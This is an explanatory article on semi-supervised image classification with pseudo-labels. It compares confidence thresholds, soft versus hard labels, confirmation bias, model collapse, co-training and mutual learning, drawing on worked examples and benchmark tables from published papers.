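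These tests used CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, with 250 labelled images. In the main experiments with the same number of labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 9% for UDA, its closest relative, 11% for MixMatch and 50% for Lee's method. A network trained only on the labelled images, with the same strong alterations, had an error rate of 39% to 42%, depending on how the alterations were chosen. With only 40 labels, the better version of FixMatch had an average error rate of 11.4%.

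Sohn and colleagues also tried one label per class. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, depending largely on which ten images were labelled, because training on unlabelled data can extend the labels of representative examples to similar images but can't make up for unrepresentative ones. With highly typical labelled images, the median accuracy was 78%, while with outliers it never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

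On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, ReMixMatch, the successor to MixMatch, had an error rate of 44.3%, compared with 48.9% for the better version of FixMatch. Unlike FixMatch, ReMixMatch adjusts its predictions so that each class appears about as often as in the labelled data. Adding this adjustment to FixMatch lowered its error to 40.1%, so a single threshold evidently had not stopped the model from favouring some classes.

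### More labels or better labels

A higher threshold leaves fewer pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are correct. Sohn and colleagues measured both effects at the end of training on one CIFAR-10 split with 250 labels. The fourth column below is the share of images kept multiplied by the share of those images with correct pseudo-labels.

| Threshold | Images kept | Wrong among those kept | Kept with a correct label | Test error |
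|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 6.4% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100.0% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 94.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.97 | 96.4% | 2.3% | 94.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 90.2% | 5.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 nearly halved the share of wrong labels without reducing the number of correct ones, because the model had become more accurate. Above 0.95, a higher threshold still lowers the share of wrong labels but also leaves fewer correct ones, though the differences in test error are too small to rank the thresholds on one data split. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity.

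However, a high threshold does the least harm at the end of training. In the two-crescent example, Chen and colleagues found that FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. The right threshold also depends on the task. On ImageNet, with labels for 10% of the images, Sohn and colleagues used 0.7 instead of 0.95.

A confidence threshold filters out wrong pseudo-labels only to the extent that the network is less confident when it is wrong. Kage and colleagues stress that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and if a network gives 0.99 to nearly every answer, its mistakes will pass the threshold along with its correct answers.

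### Thresholds that adapt

FixMatch uses one confidence threshold, τ, for all classes, so the classes that the model learns first supply most of the early pseudo-labels. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lowers the threshold for classes that the model learns more slowly. It counts how many unlabelled images the model assigns to each class with a confidence above τ, and divides each count by the largest one to get a ratio β. The threshold for the class is then τ · β/(2 − β).

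Suppose that τ is 0.95 and that 4,000 images have passed as cars but only 2,000 as cats. For cats, β is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5, and the threshold falls to about 0.32, so the photograph with a 0.705 probability of "cat" now counts. The threshold for cars stays at 0.95. Early in training, if the number of images that have never passed is bigger than the largest class count, β is calculated by dividing by that number instead. All the thresholds therefore start near zero, and a class that happens to lead early doesn't determine the thresholds of the others.

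Counting predictions this way assumes that classes are about equally common, so a rare class gets a low threshold even if the model has learned it well.

*FreeMatch* (2022) replaces the fixed τ with a running average of the model's confidence on unlabelled images. For each class, it multiplies this value by the model's average probability for that class divided by the highest average for any class. If average confidence is 0.8 and the average probability for "cat" is 60% of the highest, the threshold for cats is 0.48. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that low thresholds early in training let the model use more data and learn faster, while higher ones later keep out wrong labels.

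SoftMatch has no cut-off. Chen and colleagues track the mean μ and variance σ² of the model's confidence. An image at or above the mean has full weight in the loss, while an image with a lower confidence c has the weight

exp(−(c − μ)² / (2σ²))

If the mean confidence were 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.1, SoftMatch would give the cat photograph, at 0.705, a weight of about 0.35. FixMatch would ignore the photograph, and Lee's method would give it full weight. SoftMatch uses soft weights but still trains on argmax labels.

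Chen and colleagues compared error rates on CIFAR and on SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.4% | 39.9% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 2.3% |

Adapting the threshold helps most when labels are scarce. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, the three methods perform almost equally. Lenient thresholds can hurt, as FlexMatch's poor result on SVHN shows. Chen and colleagues attribute that result to too many wrong pseudo-labels at the start of training. FixMatch does better here on CIFAR-10 than in the original experiments, where its error rate averaged 11.4%. This may be partly because the runs were scored differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who report the same FixMatch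 figures, used each run's best checkpoint on the test set, whereas Sohn and colleagues used the median of the last 20 checkpoints.

SoftMatch also gives extra weight to classes that the model rarely predicts, and how it does this depends on the labels being hard. Suppose the model's average probabilities for "cat" and "car" are each three times its average for "dog". Correcting for this would change the photograph's probabilities from (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) to about (0.464, 0.513, 0.023). A soft label would then be split almost evenly between cat and dog, but an argmax label would switch from "cat" to "dog". Chen and colleagues therefore use the corrected probabilities only to calculate the weight, and take the label from the original ones.

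### Sharpened soft labels

A sharpened label, made with a temperature below 1, falls between the unaltered soft label and the argmax label. It pushes the model towards its top answer, but less strongly than an argmax label does (see the gradient table). Sharpening changes every distribution except one that is completely certain or exactly tied, so a model that keeps training on sharpened copies of its own predictions still drifts towards a hard label.

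After averaging and sharpening its predictions, MixMatch blends random pairs of images, together with their labels, and trains on the blends. Kage and colleagues describe this as a way to prevent overconfident predictions. The blending softens the labels that MixMatch has just sharpened. UDA, like FixMatch, labels a lightly altered image, discards the label if confidence is too low, and trains on a strongly altered copy. The main difference is that UDA sharpens its labels instead of making them hard. *DoubleMatch* (2022), an extension of FixMatch, credits UDA with introducing these confidence-based labels.

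Whether the labels are hard or sharpened seems to matter little under a strict threshold. Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's hard labels with sharpened ones at several temperatures and found no significant change as long as they kept the threshold. This is expected, because a strict threshold removes the examples on which soft and hard labels would differ most. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, the other classes share at most 0.05. Sharpening at T = 0.5 then turns a two-way split of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.997 and 0.003, which is practically a hard label.

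In the original comparison on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1% and UDA had 8.8%. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues reimplemented both, FixMatch had 4.9% and UDA had 5.2%. The larger gap in the original comparison probably came more from training details than from the form of the labels.

### What large pretrained models change

Kage and colleagues report that hard labels are still the dominant choice in semi-supervised vision, whereas distillation research favours soft ones. In their results for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, FixMatch reaches 95.7% accuracy and the best method reaches 96.9%. The top two methods both use soft pseudo-labels, but they also adjust those labels during training to improve the resulting model, so their lead of about one point isn't clear evidence that soft labels work better.

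Researchers designed these methods for networks that start from random weights. Many vision systems now start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images, or DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether unlabelled images still help. They chose six datasets on which the pretrained models did poorly without further training, and they tuned every method without using extra labels. On average, training on the labelled images alone often matched or beat FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch.

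The averages obscure a pattern that is clearest in the results for LoRA, a technique that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows accuracy on each dataset with the larger of the two amounts of labeled data.

| Task | Labels per class | CLIP, labelled only | CLIP, FixMatch | DINOv2, labelled only | DINOv2, FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 6 | 64.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
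| Scenes | 6 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Satellite images | 2 | 72.1% | 77.4% | 63.1% | 66.7% |
| Eye disease | 80 | 42.2% | 39.1% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| Counting objects | 20 | 50.8% | 42.6% | 61.7% | 41.0% |
| Estimating distance | 10 | 64.3% | 52.6% | 71.7% | 42.9% |

FixMatch helped or did no harm on the first three tasks and hurt on the last three. The cluster assumption may explain this. A forest and a kitchen are different kinds of scene, but neighbouring grades of an eye disease, or neighbouring ranges of distance, lie on a scale with no natural gaps. The number of labels also mattered. With half as many labels, FixMatch did worse on the satellite images than training on labelled data alone, with both models.

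Zhang, Mai and colleagues responded by dropping the threshold. They trained four versions of the pretrained models on the labelled images, let each version cast one vote per unlabelled image, and averaged the votes. If three versions vote for "cat" and one for "dog", the soft label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog, which records how far the versions disagreed. Averaging the models' probabilities worked less well because the consistently more confident models dominated the result. A pretrained model retrained on the averaged votes reached about 61% accuracy across the six datasets, compared with 52% to 56% for training on labelled images alone. Retraining on a single model's hard labels was no better on average than using only the labelled images, so the improvement came from combining several models.

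Thresholded methods look much better on more familiar datasets. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also kept the pretrained model frozen. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, labelled-only training reached 64.4%, FixMatch 77.3% and FlexMatch 79.4%. With 100 labels per class, FixMatch's lead over labelled-only training shrank to 1.7 points. CIFAR-100 suits pseudo-labels unusually well because a simple classifier on top of frozen DINOv2 could already reach 88% on it, as Zhang, Mai and colleagues found.

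Liu and colleagues' own method chooses each image's training target based on the model's confidence. If confidence is 0.7 or above, the image gets a hard label. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it gets the model's unsharpened soft label, which still produces a gradient because the model trains on a strongly altered copy of the image. Below 0.3, training only discourages the model from settling on its current top answer. The method trains a separate set of LoRA matrices on each of the three groups. It reached 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with four labeled images per class.

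Adding the soft-label group to the hard-label group improved accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on a dataset of food photographs with two labels per class, about as much as the results varied between runs. But the design may understate the value of soft labels, because the final model uses only the matrices trained on true and hard labels. The soft labels can affect its predictions only through the last layer, which all three groups share.

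## How does self-labelling reinforce its own mistakes?

On an unlabelled image, a wrong pseudo-label enters the loss in the same way as a right one, so training makes the model more confident in both and harder to correct. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) had used the term to describe the same imbalance in terms of the loss. If a model's own targets carry too much weight, departing from them increases the loss more than misclassifying a labelled example does, and the model stops learning anything new.

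### From 0.6 to 0.95

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and then trains on its own label. Each update subtracts the gradient from the logits, and the model then relabels the photograph. The table shows the probability of "cat", the wrong answer, as training proceeds.

| Updates | Own soft label | Sharpened label, T = 0.5 | Argmax label |
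|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Training on the unaltered soft label produces no gradient, so the model doesn't change. With the argmax label, the model's confidence in its mistake passes 0.95, the usual FixMatch threshold, at the ninth update. Sharpening starts with a target of 0.69 instead of 1, but the target rises as that confidence grows, and the model passes the threshold at the thirteenth update, only four later than with the argmax label.

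With a threshold from the start, the model would not train on this photograph's label while its probability was 0.6. That probability can still rise, because the model uses the same weights for every image. If it has confidently labelled some similar dogs as cats, training on those labels also raises the probability of "cat" for this photograph. Once that probability passes the threshold, the model trains on this photograph too, which helps push other images over the threshold. A threshold delays such a mistake but does not remove it afterwards.

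True labels counteract the model's mistakes, but often too weakly to correct them. Suppose ten photographs of dogs are so alike that the model has to give them all the same prediction. One has the true label "dog", and the other nine have the model's own mistaken argmax label, "cat". Cross-entropy is lowest when the shared prediction equals the average label, so the model learns to predict "cat" with probability 0.9.

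### Soft labels that still overfit

Arazo and colleagues used soft pseudo-labels, which they had found to work better than hard ones. At the end of each pass through the data, they stored the network's probabilities for every unlabelled image and used them as targets for the next pass. Since the targets came from a slightly older network, the gradient was not zero. They also added two terms to the loss, the entropy term described earlier and one that discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class.

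This basic version reached high accuracy on its training targets but did badly on new images. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, its error rate was 52.4%. In a later comparison, a network trained on 500 true labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%. That network was trained with more varied image alterations, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but training on the unlabelled images may well have raised the basic version's error rate.

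Arazo and colleagues reduced the error with two changes. They used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, as MixMatch also does. This makes targets less certain and individual labels harder to memorise. They also set a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of images used for one update. With 500 labels and batches of 100, an average batch contained about one labelled image. They raised this to 16 by repeating the labelled images more often.

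| Error rate | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup produced nearly all of the improvement. With 500, neither mixup nor repeating the true labels was enough alone. Increasing the repetition to 64 true labels per batch raised the error from 13.7% to 19.4%, presumably because the network trained on the same few images too often. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's confidence in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training, and that both changes reduced it.

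So soft labels did not prevent confirmation bias, but the entropy term was also making the predictions they came from more confident. With both remedies in place but only a weak penalty for favouring one class, raising the weight of the entropy term from 0.1 to 2 increased the error with 500 labels from 22.9% to 84.0%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. With a strong class penalty, the error at the same entropy weight of 2 was only 23.4%. Pushing the network towards confidence seems to be most harmful when nothing stops it from confidently predicting the same class for every input.

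How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. A Wide ResNet, which has a different design, still had an error rate of 29.5% with both remedies. Arazo and colleagues found that it was fitting wrong pseudo-labels and failing to learn the true labels. Changing colours at random and using dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the error rate to 10.9%. With 250 labels, the full method gave an error rate of 9.4% on their main network but about 24% on two others.

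### Early mistakes and uneven classes

Early mistakes have more time to spread, and a model with few labels makes more of them. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained FlexMatch on two interlocking crescents of points with 2, 5, 10 or 20 labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20 labels, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, self-training corrected only a few more pseudo-labels.

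They then added pseudo-labels from a clustering algorithm to the two-label model's training for five passes through the data, either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, the added labels helped more the earlier they were introduced. Timing isn't the only possible reason, because the clustering labels were mostly more accurate than the model's own at the start, and that advantage would have shrunk as the model improved.

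A version of the same loop affects rare classes. A model that has seen few examples of a class rarely predicts it confidently, so the class receives few pseudo-labels and becomes even rarer in the training data. Gilhuber and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST in which half of the classes had only about 10% of the images. FixMatch's pseudo-labels were less evenly spread across the classes than on ordinary MNIST. With 250 randomly chosen labels, FixMatch reached 69.0% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 68.9% for training on the labelled images alone.

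Pseudo-labels can narrow what a model learns even when they are correct. In a modified version of MNIST, most images of each digit were near-copies in one style. FixMatch's confident labels were right more often than on ordinary MNIST, but its test accuracy was lower because it kept training on styles it had already learned.

### Steadier targets and stricter selection

Mean Teacher slows the path from a new mistake to the next target. The student learns by gradient descent, while the teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's weights θ:

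θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 early in training, so that the student's poor first weights would quickly lose their influence on the teacher's, and to 0.999 later. At 0.999, the student's current weights contribute only a thousandth of the teacher's new weights at each update. The student learns to match the teacher's soft targets under different noise.

On SVHN with 250 labels, Mean Teacher had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 9.7% when the current weights served as the teacher and 27.8% when training used the labels alone. The advantage over current weights was smaller on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, at 12.3% against 13.2%. The method requires a second copy of the weights and some tuning, since results worsened quickly when α left a fairly narrow range. Averaging also can't keep a lasting mistake out of the teacher. After 1,000 updates at α = 0.999, about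 63% of the teacher's weights come from those updates, so an error that persists in the student throughout them will mostly have reached the teacher.

Another approach makes it harder for wrong labels to qualify. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) adds a stability test to the usual confidence threshold. The method runs each image through the network ten times with dropout on and measures how much the predicted probability varies. A pseudo-label must have a probability of at least 0.7 and a standard deviation of at most 0.05. For images without such a label, the network can still learn to rule out classes to which it consistently gives tiny probabilities.

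On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, the error rates were:

| Training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| True labels only | 27.7% |
| All pseudo-labels | 22.6% |
| Confidence threshold | 16.5% |
| Confidence threshold, probabilities recalibrated with dropout | 13.7% |
| Confidence and stability thresholds | 8.1% |

In the first round of labelling, 72% of all pseudo-labels were correct, and a confidence threshold raised this only to 77%. Adding the stability test left 20,217 labels, of which 95% were correct. After ten rounds, the method used 93% of the pseudo-labels, and 90% of those were correct. The method needs ten predictions for each image in every round of labelling. Some mistakes will still pass the stability test, because a network can give the same wrong answer every time, whichever units are switched off.

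A stricter test is possible when the task rules out some answers. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) matched entries in Chinese and English knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and other things. Each entry can have only one true counterpart. When a model accepted every sufficiently close pair as a pseudo-label, both correct and wrong matches increased from round to round. The researchers removed conflicting matches by requiring one-to-one pairs. They then kept only the pairs on which several separately trained models agreed, which greatly reduced the remaining errors. Using several models multiplies the training compute by the number of models and does not remove errors they all share.

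### Fresh weights and new labels

*Self-Training* (2022) describes the classic form of self-training, in which an example leaves the unlabelled pool once it has a pseudo-label, so a wrong label is permanent. Relabelling every image in each round allows wrong labels to be corrected, but a network that has memorised a label will probably predict it again. Rizve and colleagues therefore relabelled every image after each round and trained a new network from random weights.

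*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) goes further by dividing the unlabelled images into two halves. It trains a network on one half and labels the other, then swaps the halves and starts again with new weights, so a network never labels an image it has just trained on. Both methods require a complete training run in every round, and the second uses only half of the unlabelled images at a time. Restarting also doesn't remove errors in the labels, and the new network may learn them again.

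None of these methods gives the model new information. People can do so by labelling a few more images, and the choice of images matters. On the MNIST set with rare classes, Gilhuber and colleagues compared labelling 250 random images with labelling 250 chosen to cover the range of images as widely as possible. FixMatch reached 69.0% accuracy with the random images and 90.3% with the chosen ones. Choosing the images on which the model's predictions were least confident gave 90.1%.

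That second strategy can do worse than random choice. With only 50 labels on the same data, it gave 38.3% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for random choice, probably because the model's early estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. It also failed on a set made up mostly of ambiguous digits, where it picked the images that were hardest for anyone to label. With 250 labels, FixMatch reached 62.1% with this strategy, 71.3% with random labels and 78.2% with labels chosen for wide coverage. Training on 250 random labels without any pseudo-labels reached 82.3%, so on this data it was better not to use the unlabelled images.

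Wen and colleagues asked for labels only once, before semi-supervised training began. They first trained a network on the images without labels to learn useful features, then chose varied images for people to label and spread those labels to similar images. The resulting pseudo-labels guided the early part of training, when the model's own pseudo-labels were least accurate. This improved accuracy by 7% on average over the baseline across four datasets. The method could also beat the baseline's accuracy with about a third of the training time, though it requires the extra stage of feature learning.

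### When self-training corrects mistakes

Self-training can correct mistakes as well as reinforce them, and it often produces a model that is more accurate than its labels. This can happen when the model adopts the majority label for similar examples. If seven of the ten photographs of dogs have the pseudo-label "dog" and three have "cat", a model that must treat them alike learns to give "dog" a probability of 0.7. When it labels the photographs again, it labels all ten "dog". If only four had been labelled "dog" and six "cat", it would label all ten "cat".

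Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove a formal version of this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Two images are neighbours if small changes can make them identical. A class has an expansion factor c if any sufficiently small group of its images, taken together with the group's neighbours in the class, is at least c times as common as the group alone. A small group of wrongly labelled images then has many correctly labelled neighbours.

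The theorem needs four things:

- fewer than a third of the images in each class have wrong pseudo-labels
- the expansion factor is greater than 3
- alterations almost never turn an image of one class into an image of another
- training rewards the model for giving the same answer to an image and its altered copies.

Write e for the error rate of the pseudo-labels and μ for the share of images whose true class an allowed alteration can change. The trained model's error rate is then at most

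2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

In this formula, the expansion factor c can be at most 1 divided by the error rate in the worst class. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, c is 9 and μ is 0.1%, the bound is 2.5% plus about 0.2%, so self-training removes at least 73% of the errors. If 30% are wrong, c can be at most 3.33, and the bound only falls to about 26% even when μ is zero.

These conditions explain several of the failures above. The limit of one third applies to each class separately, so a model that mislabels half of a rare class has no guarantee, however accurate it is overall. The guarantee also fails if some style of a digit has few neighbours in the rest of its class. Ambiguous classes break the requirement that alterations keep images in their own class. On Gilhuber and colleagues' ambiguous digits, FixMatch with up to 200 true labels got more than 40% of its confident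 pseudo-labels wrong.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so self-training may work without them. They are also hard to check on real data, because the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Expansion is a property of all the images that could occur, and the theorem relies on the network's predictions also being consistent on images outside the training set. To test whether expansion was plausible, Wei and colleagues searched the images a generator could produce, using them as a stand-in for all possible images. They found correctly classified images close to typical misclassified ones, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem describes the best solution to the training problem, which ordinary training may not find.

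### Errors across generations

Semi-supervised learning uses real images, even when a model supplies the labels. When each model instead trains entirely on data generated by the previous one, errors can accumulate over generations, a problem called model collapse. This can happen even if no model is biased toward a particular mistake.

In the earlier example, the possible completions of "The animal asleep on the sofa is a" are "cat", "dog" and "car", with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If each model completes the sentence 100 times and the next model learns the resulting frequencies exactly, a word missing from one set of completions can never return. Each set is a fair sample from the model that produced it, but the first still has a 3% chance of containing no "car". Variety, measured as the chance that two completions differ, starts at 0.43 and shrinks by an average of 1% per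 generation, to about 0.16 after 100 generations. Eventually only one word is left, and in about 30% of runs of this process it isn't "cat".

How quickly self-labelling reinforces a mistake depends on the form of the label. If a model rates "cat" as the most likely class, argmax labels would leave only "cat" after one generation. Soft labels would preserve all the probabilities, provided that each model copied its predecessor's perfectly.

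Adding real data limits the damage. If 10 of each generation's 100 sentences are newly drawn from the original source, a lost word can come back, and average variety settles at about 95% of its original level instead of falling to zero. Keeping old data also helps. If each generation trains on the original 100 sentences plus everything that all earlier models wrote, average variety never falls below about 98%, because each new sample makes up a smaller share of the total and so adds less error than the one before. The first method requires a reliable way to tell real text from generated text, and the second requires a dataset that keeps growing.

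This protection is much weaker when the generated data is biased as well as noisy. Suppose each model always writes its most probable word, as it would after training on argmax labels or on its own majority vote. With 10% real sentences in every generation, "cat" settles at 0.97 instead of 0.705. Keeping all the old data gives a worse result, because the original sentences' share of the total shrinks toward zero. The probability of "cat" then approaches 1.

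## What can a peer teach that a model cannot teach itself?

A model that labels its own data repeats its mistakes in the labels, so training on those labels can't reveal the mistakes. Labels from a second model can reveal them if that model makes different mistakes. How much a peer can teach therefore depends on how much the two models differ, but most peer-training methods make them more alike.

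### Co-training and independent views

In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training, in which two learners label examples for each other. Each learner uses only one part of every example, called a view. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it. Both learners start from a few labelled pages. Each then labels more pages, and its most confident labels become training data for the other.

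*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) sets out what Blum and Mitchell assumed. Each view must be sufficient to classify the page without the other. The two views, x₁ and x₂, must also be independent once the class y is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | y) = P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | y)

Blum and Mitchell proved that unlabelled data can make weak classifiers arbitrarily accurate if, among web pages of the same class, the text of a page doesn't help predict the text of the links pointing to it.

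Suppose the first learner mislabels 20% of the pages in each class. If the views are independent, nothing in the links distinguishes these pages from the rest of their class, so the wrong labels look like random noise to the second learner. About 80% of the labels are right in every group of pages with similar links, and the second learner can correct nearly all the wrong ones by adopting each group's majority label. The first learner could not correct its own labels this way, because it tends to give the same wrong label to all pages with similar wording.

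In real data, views are rarely independent. Later theorists showed that a condition called expansion is enough for co-training to succeed, and Wei and colleagues used a related condition for self-training. But the co-training results do not cover two learners that see the same input, as neural networks usually do.

### How shared mistakes reduce a peer's value

The correlation between two models' errors measures how far they are from independence. Suppose that both models have an error rate of e on a yes-or-no question, and that the correlation between their errors is r. The probability that both are wrong is

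e² + r·e(1 − e)

The first term is the probability for independent errors, and the second is the covariance of the errors. The probability that both are right is (1 − e)² + r·e(1 − e). With an error rate of 20%, this gives:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Examples agreed on | Wrong among those agreed on | Peer right when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14% | 40% |
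| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

If the errors are independent, keeping only the labels both models agree on cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%, but leaves about a third of the examples unlabeled. If the errors coincide, the peer's labels are the same as the model's own. The last column shows how often a peer's label would correct a mistake, which is proportional to 1 − r.

More classes make agreement more informative, because two wrong models agree only if they choose the same wrong answer. With ten classes and independent errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, about 0.7% of the agreed labels would be wrong. In practice errors are not spread evenly, since most image classifiers are more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a car.

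When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Finding out requires other information, such as a true label.

### Deep Mutual Learning

In Deep Mutual Learning, every example has a true label. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues train two networks on the same images from different random starting weights. If y is the true label, written as a one-hot distribution, the two losses are

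L₁ = H(y, p₁) + KL(p₂‖p₁)

L₂ = H(y, p₂) + KL(p₁‖p₂)

The networks take turns. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Compute both networks' predictions.
2. Update the first network using L₁.
3. Compute the predictions again, since the first network has changed.
4. Update the second network using L₂.

With K networks, each one matches all the others:

Lₖ = H(y, pₖ) + (1/(K − 1)) Σₗ≠ₖ KL(pₗ‖pₖ)

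Two networks that start untrained could push each other towards wrong predictions when each learns from the other. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues called this danger "groupthink" and argued that the true labels prevent it. The gradient for the first network's logits is (p₁ − y) + (p₁ − p₂), which is zero when p₁ is halfway between the true label y and the peer's prediction p₂. A wrong class can therefore never receive more than half of the combined target, even if the peer gives it a probability of 1. For example, if a photograph shows a dog and the peer gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", the combined target is 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". With K networks, dividing the sum of the peer terms by K − 1 preserves this balance.

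The networks all train on the true labels, so they soon give the same top answers on the training images. They can still learn from one another how probable the other answers are, because networks with different starting weights rank those answers differently.

On CIFAR-100, every network in every pairing did better than it did alone:

| Pair | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when trained together |
|---|---|---|
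| ResNet-32 and ResNet-32 | 68.99% and 68.99% | 71.19% and 70.75% |
| MobileNet and ResNet-32 | 73.65% and 68.99% | 76.13% and 71.10% |
| MobileNet and MobileNet | 73.65% and 73.65% | 76.21% and 76.10% |
| Wide ResNet and ResNet-32 | 78.69% and 68.99% | 78.96% and 70.73% |
| Wide ResNet and MobileNet | 78.69% and 73.65% | 80.28% and 77.39% |
| Wide ResNet and Wide ResNet | 78.69% and 78.69% | 80.28% and 80.08% |

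The Wide ResNet, with 36.5 million parameters, gained as much from MobileNet, with 3.3 million, as from a network of its own size.

The second test used Market-1501, a set of photographs of pedestrians from six cameras. The task is to find other photographs of the same person, and none of the people in the test set appear in the training set. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when the right person's photographs come nearer the top of the search results. A MobileNet scored 46.1 when trained alone and 52.2 when trained with a peer. When the networks were first trained on ImageNet, the scores were 60.7 and 68.8. The average score also rose as more MobileNets trained together.

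Mutual learning made the networks' predictions less certain. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the average entropy of a ResNet-32's predictions was 1.71 when it trained with a peer and 0.26 when it trained alone. On Market-1501, networks trained alone and with peers fitted the training data equally well, but when Zhang, Xiang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the loss rose much more for the network trained alone. They take this as a sign that training with peers led to a more robust solution, the kind that usually works better on new data.

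With five MobileNets on Market-1501, averaging the peers' predictions into a single target worked less well than matching each peer separately. *Deep Mutual Learning* attributes this to the average being more sharply peaked at the true class and so containing less information about the other classes. That doesn't fit the paper's formula, which takes the ordinary mean of the peers' probabilities. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so matching four peers separately gives exactly the same gradient as matching the mean of their probabilities. The mean also has at least as much entropy as the peers have on average.

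Averaging logits would produce a sharper target than averaging probabilities. If two peers give (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), averaging their probabilities gives (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and averaging their logits gives about (0.76, 0.12, 0.12). The worse result may therefore have come from a different way of averaging or some other difference between the runs.

### A peer compared with a finished teacher

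Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found that a network did better when it trained alongside a peer than when it learned from a teacher that had already finished training. A ResNet-32 reached 69.48% on CIFAR-100 with a finished Wide ResNet as its teacher, and 70.73% when the two trained together. On Market-1501, learning from a finished MobileNet lowered another MobileNet's score from 46.1 to 45.2, while training the two together raised it to 51.3.

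In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) trace the CIFAR-100 result to an overfitted teacher. They reproduced the lower figure of about 69.5% with a Wide ResNet teacher that had reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images. With a different saved version of the teacher, the ResNet-32 reached 70.7%, the same as with a peer. If a teacher has memorised the training labels, its predictions add little to them. A peer avoids this problem for a while because it is still learning, but a teacher saved at the right moment also avoids it.

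Anil and colleagues train several copies of a model at the same time, a method they call codistillation. Each copy learns to match the average prediction of the others as well as the true labels. The matching begins only after a period of ordinary training, because early predictions are of little use and early matching would make the copies too similar. Anil and colleagues expected only minor gains in quality over well-tuned distillation, and were more interested in speed.

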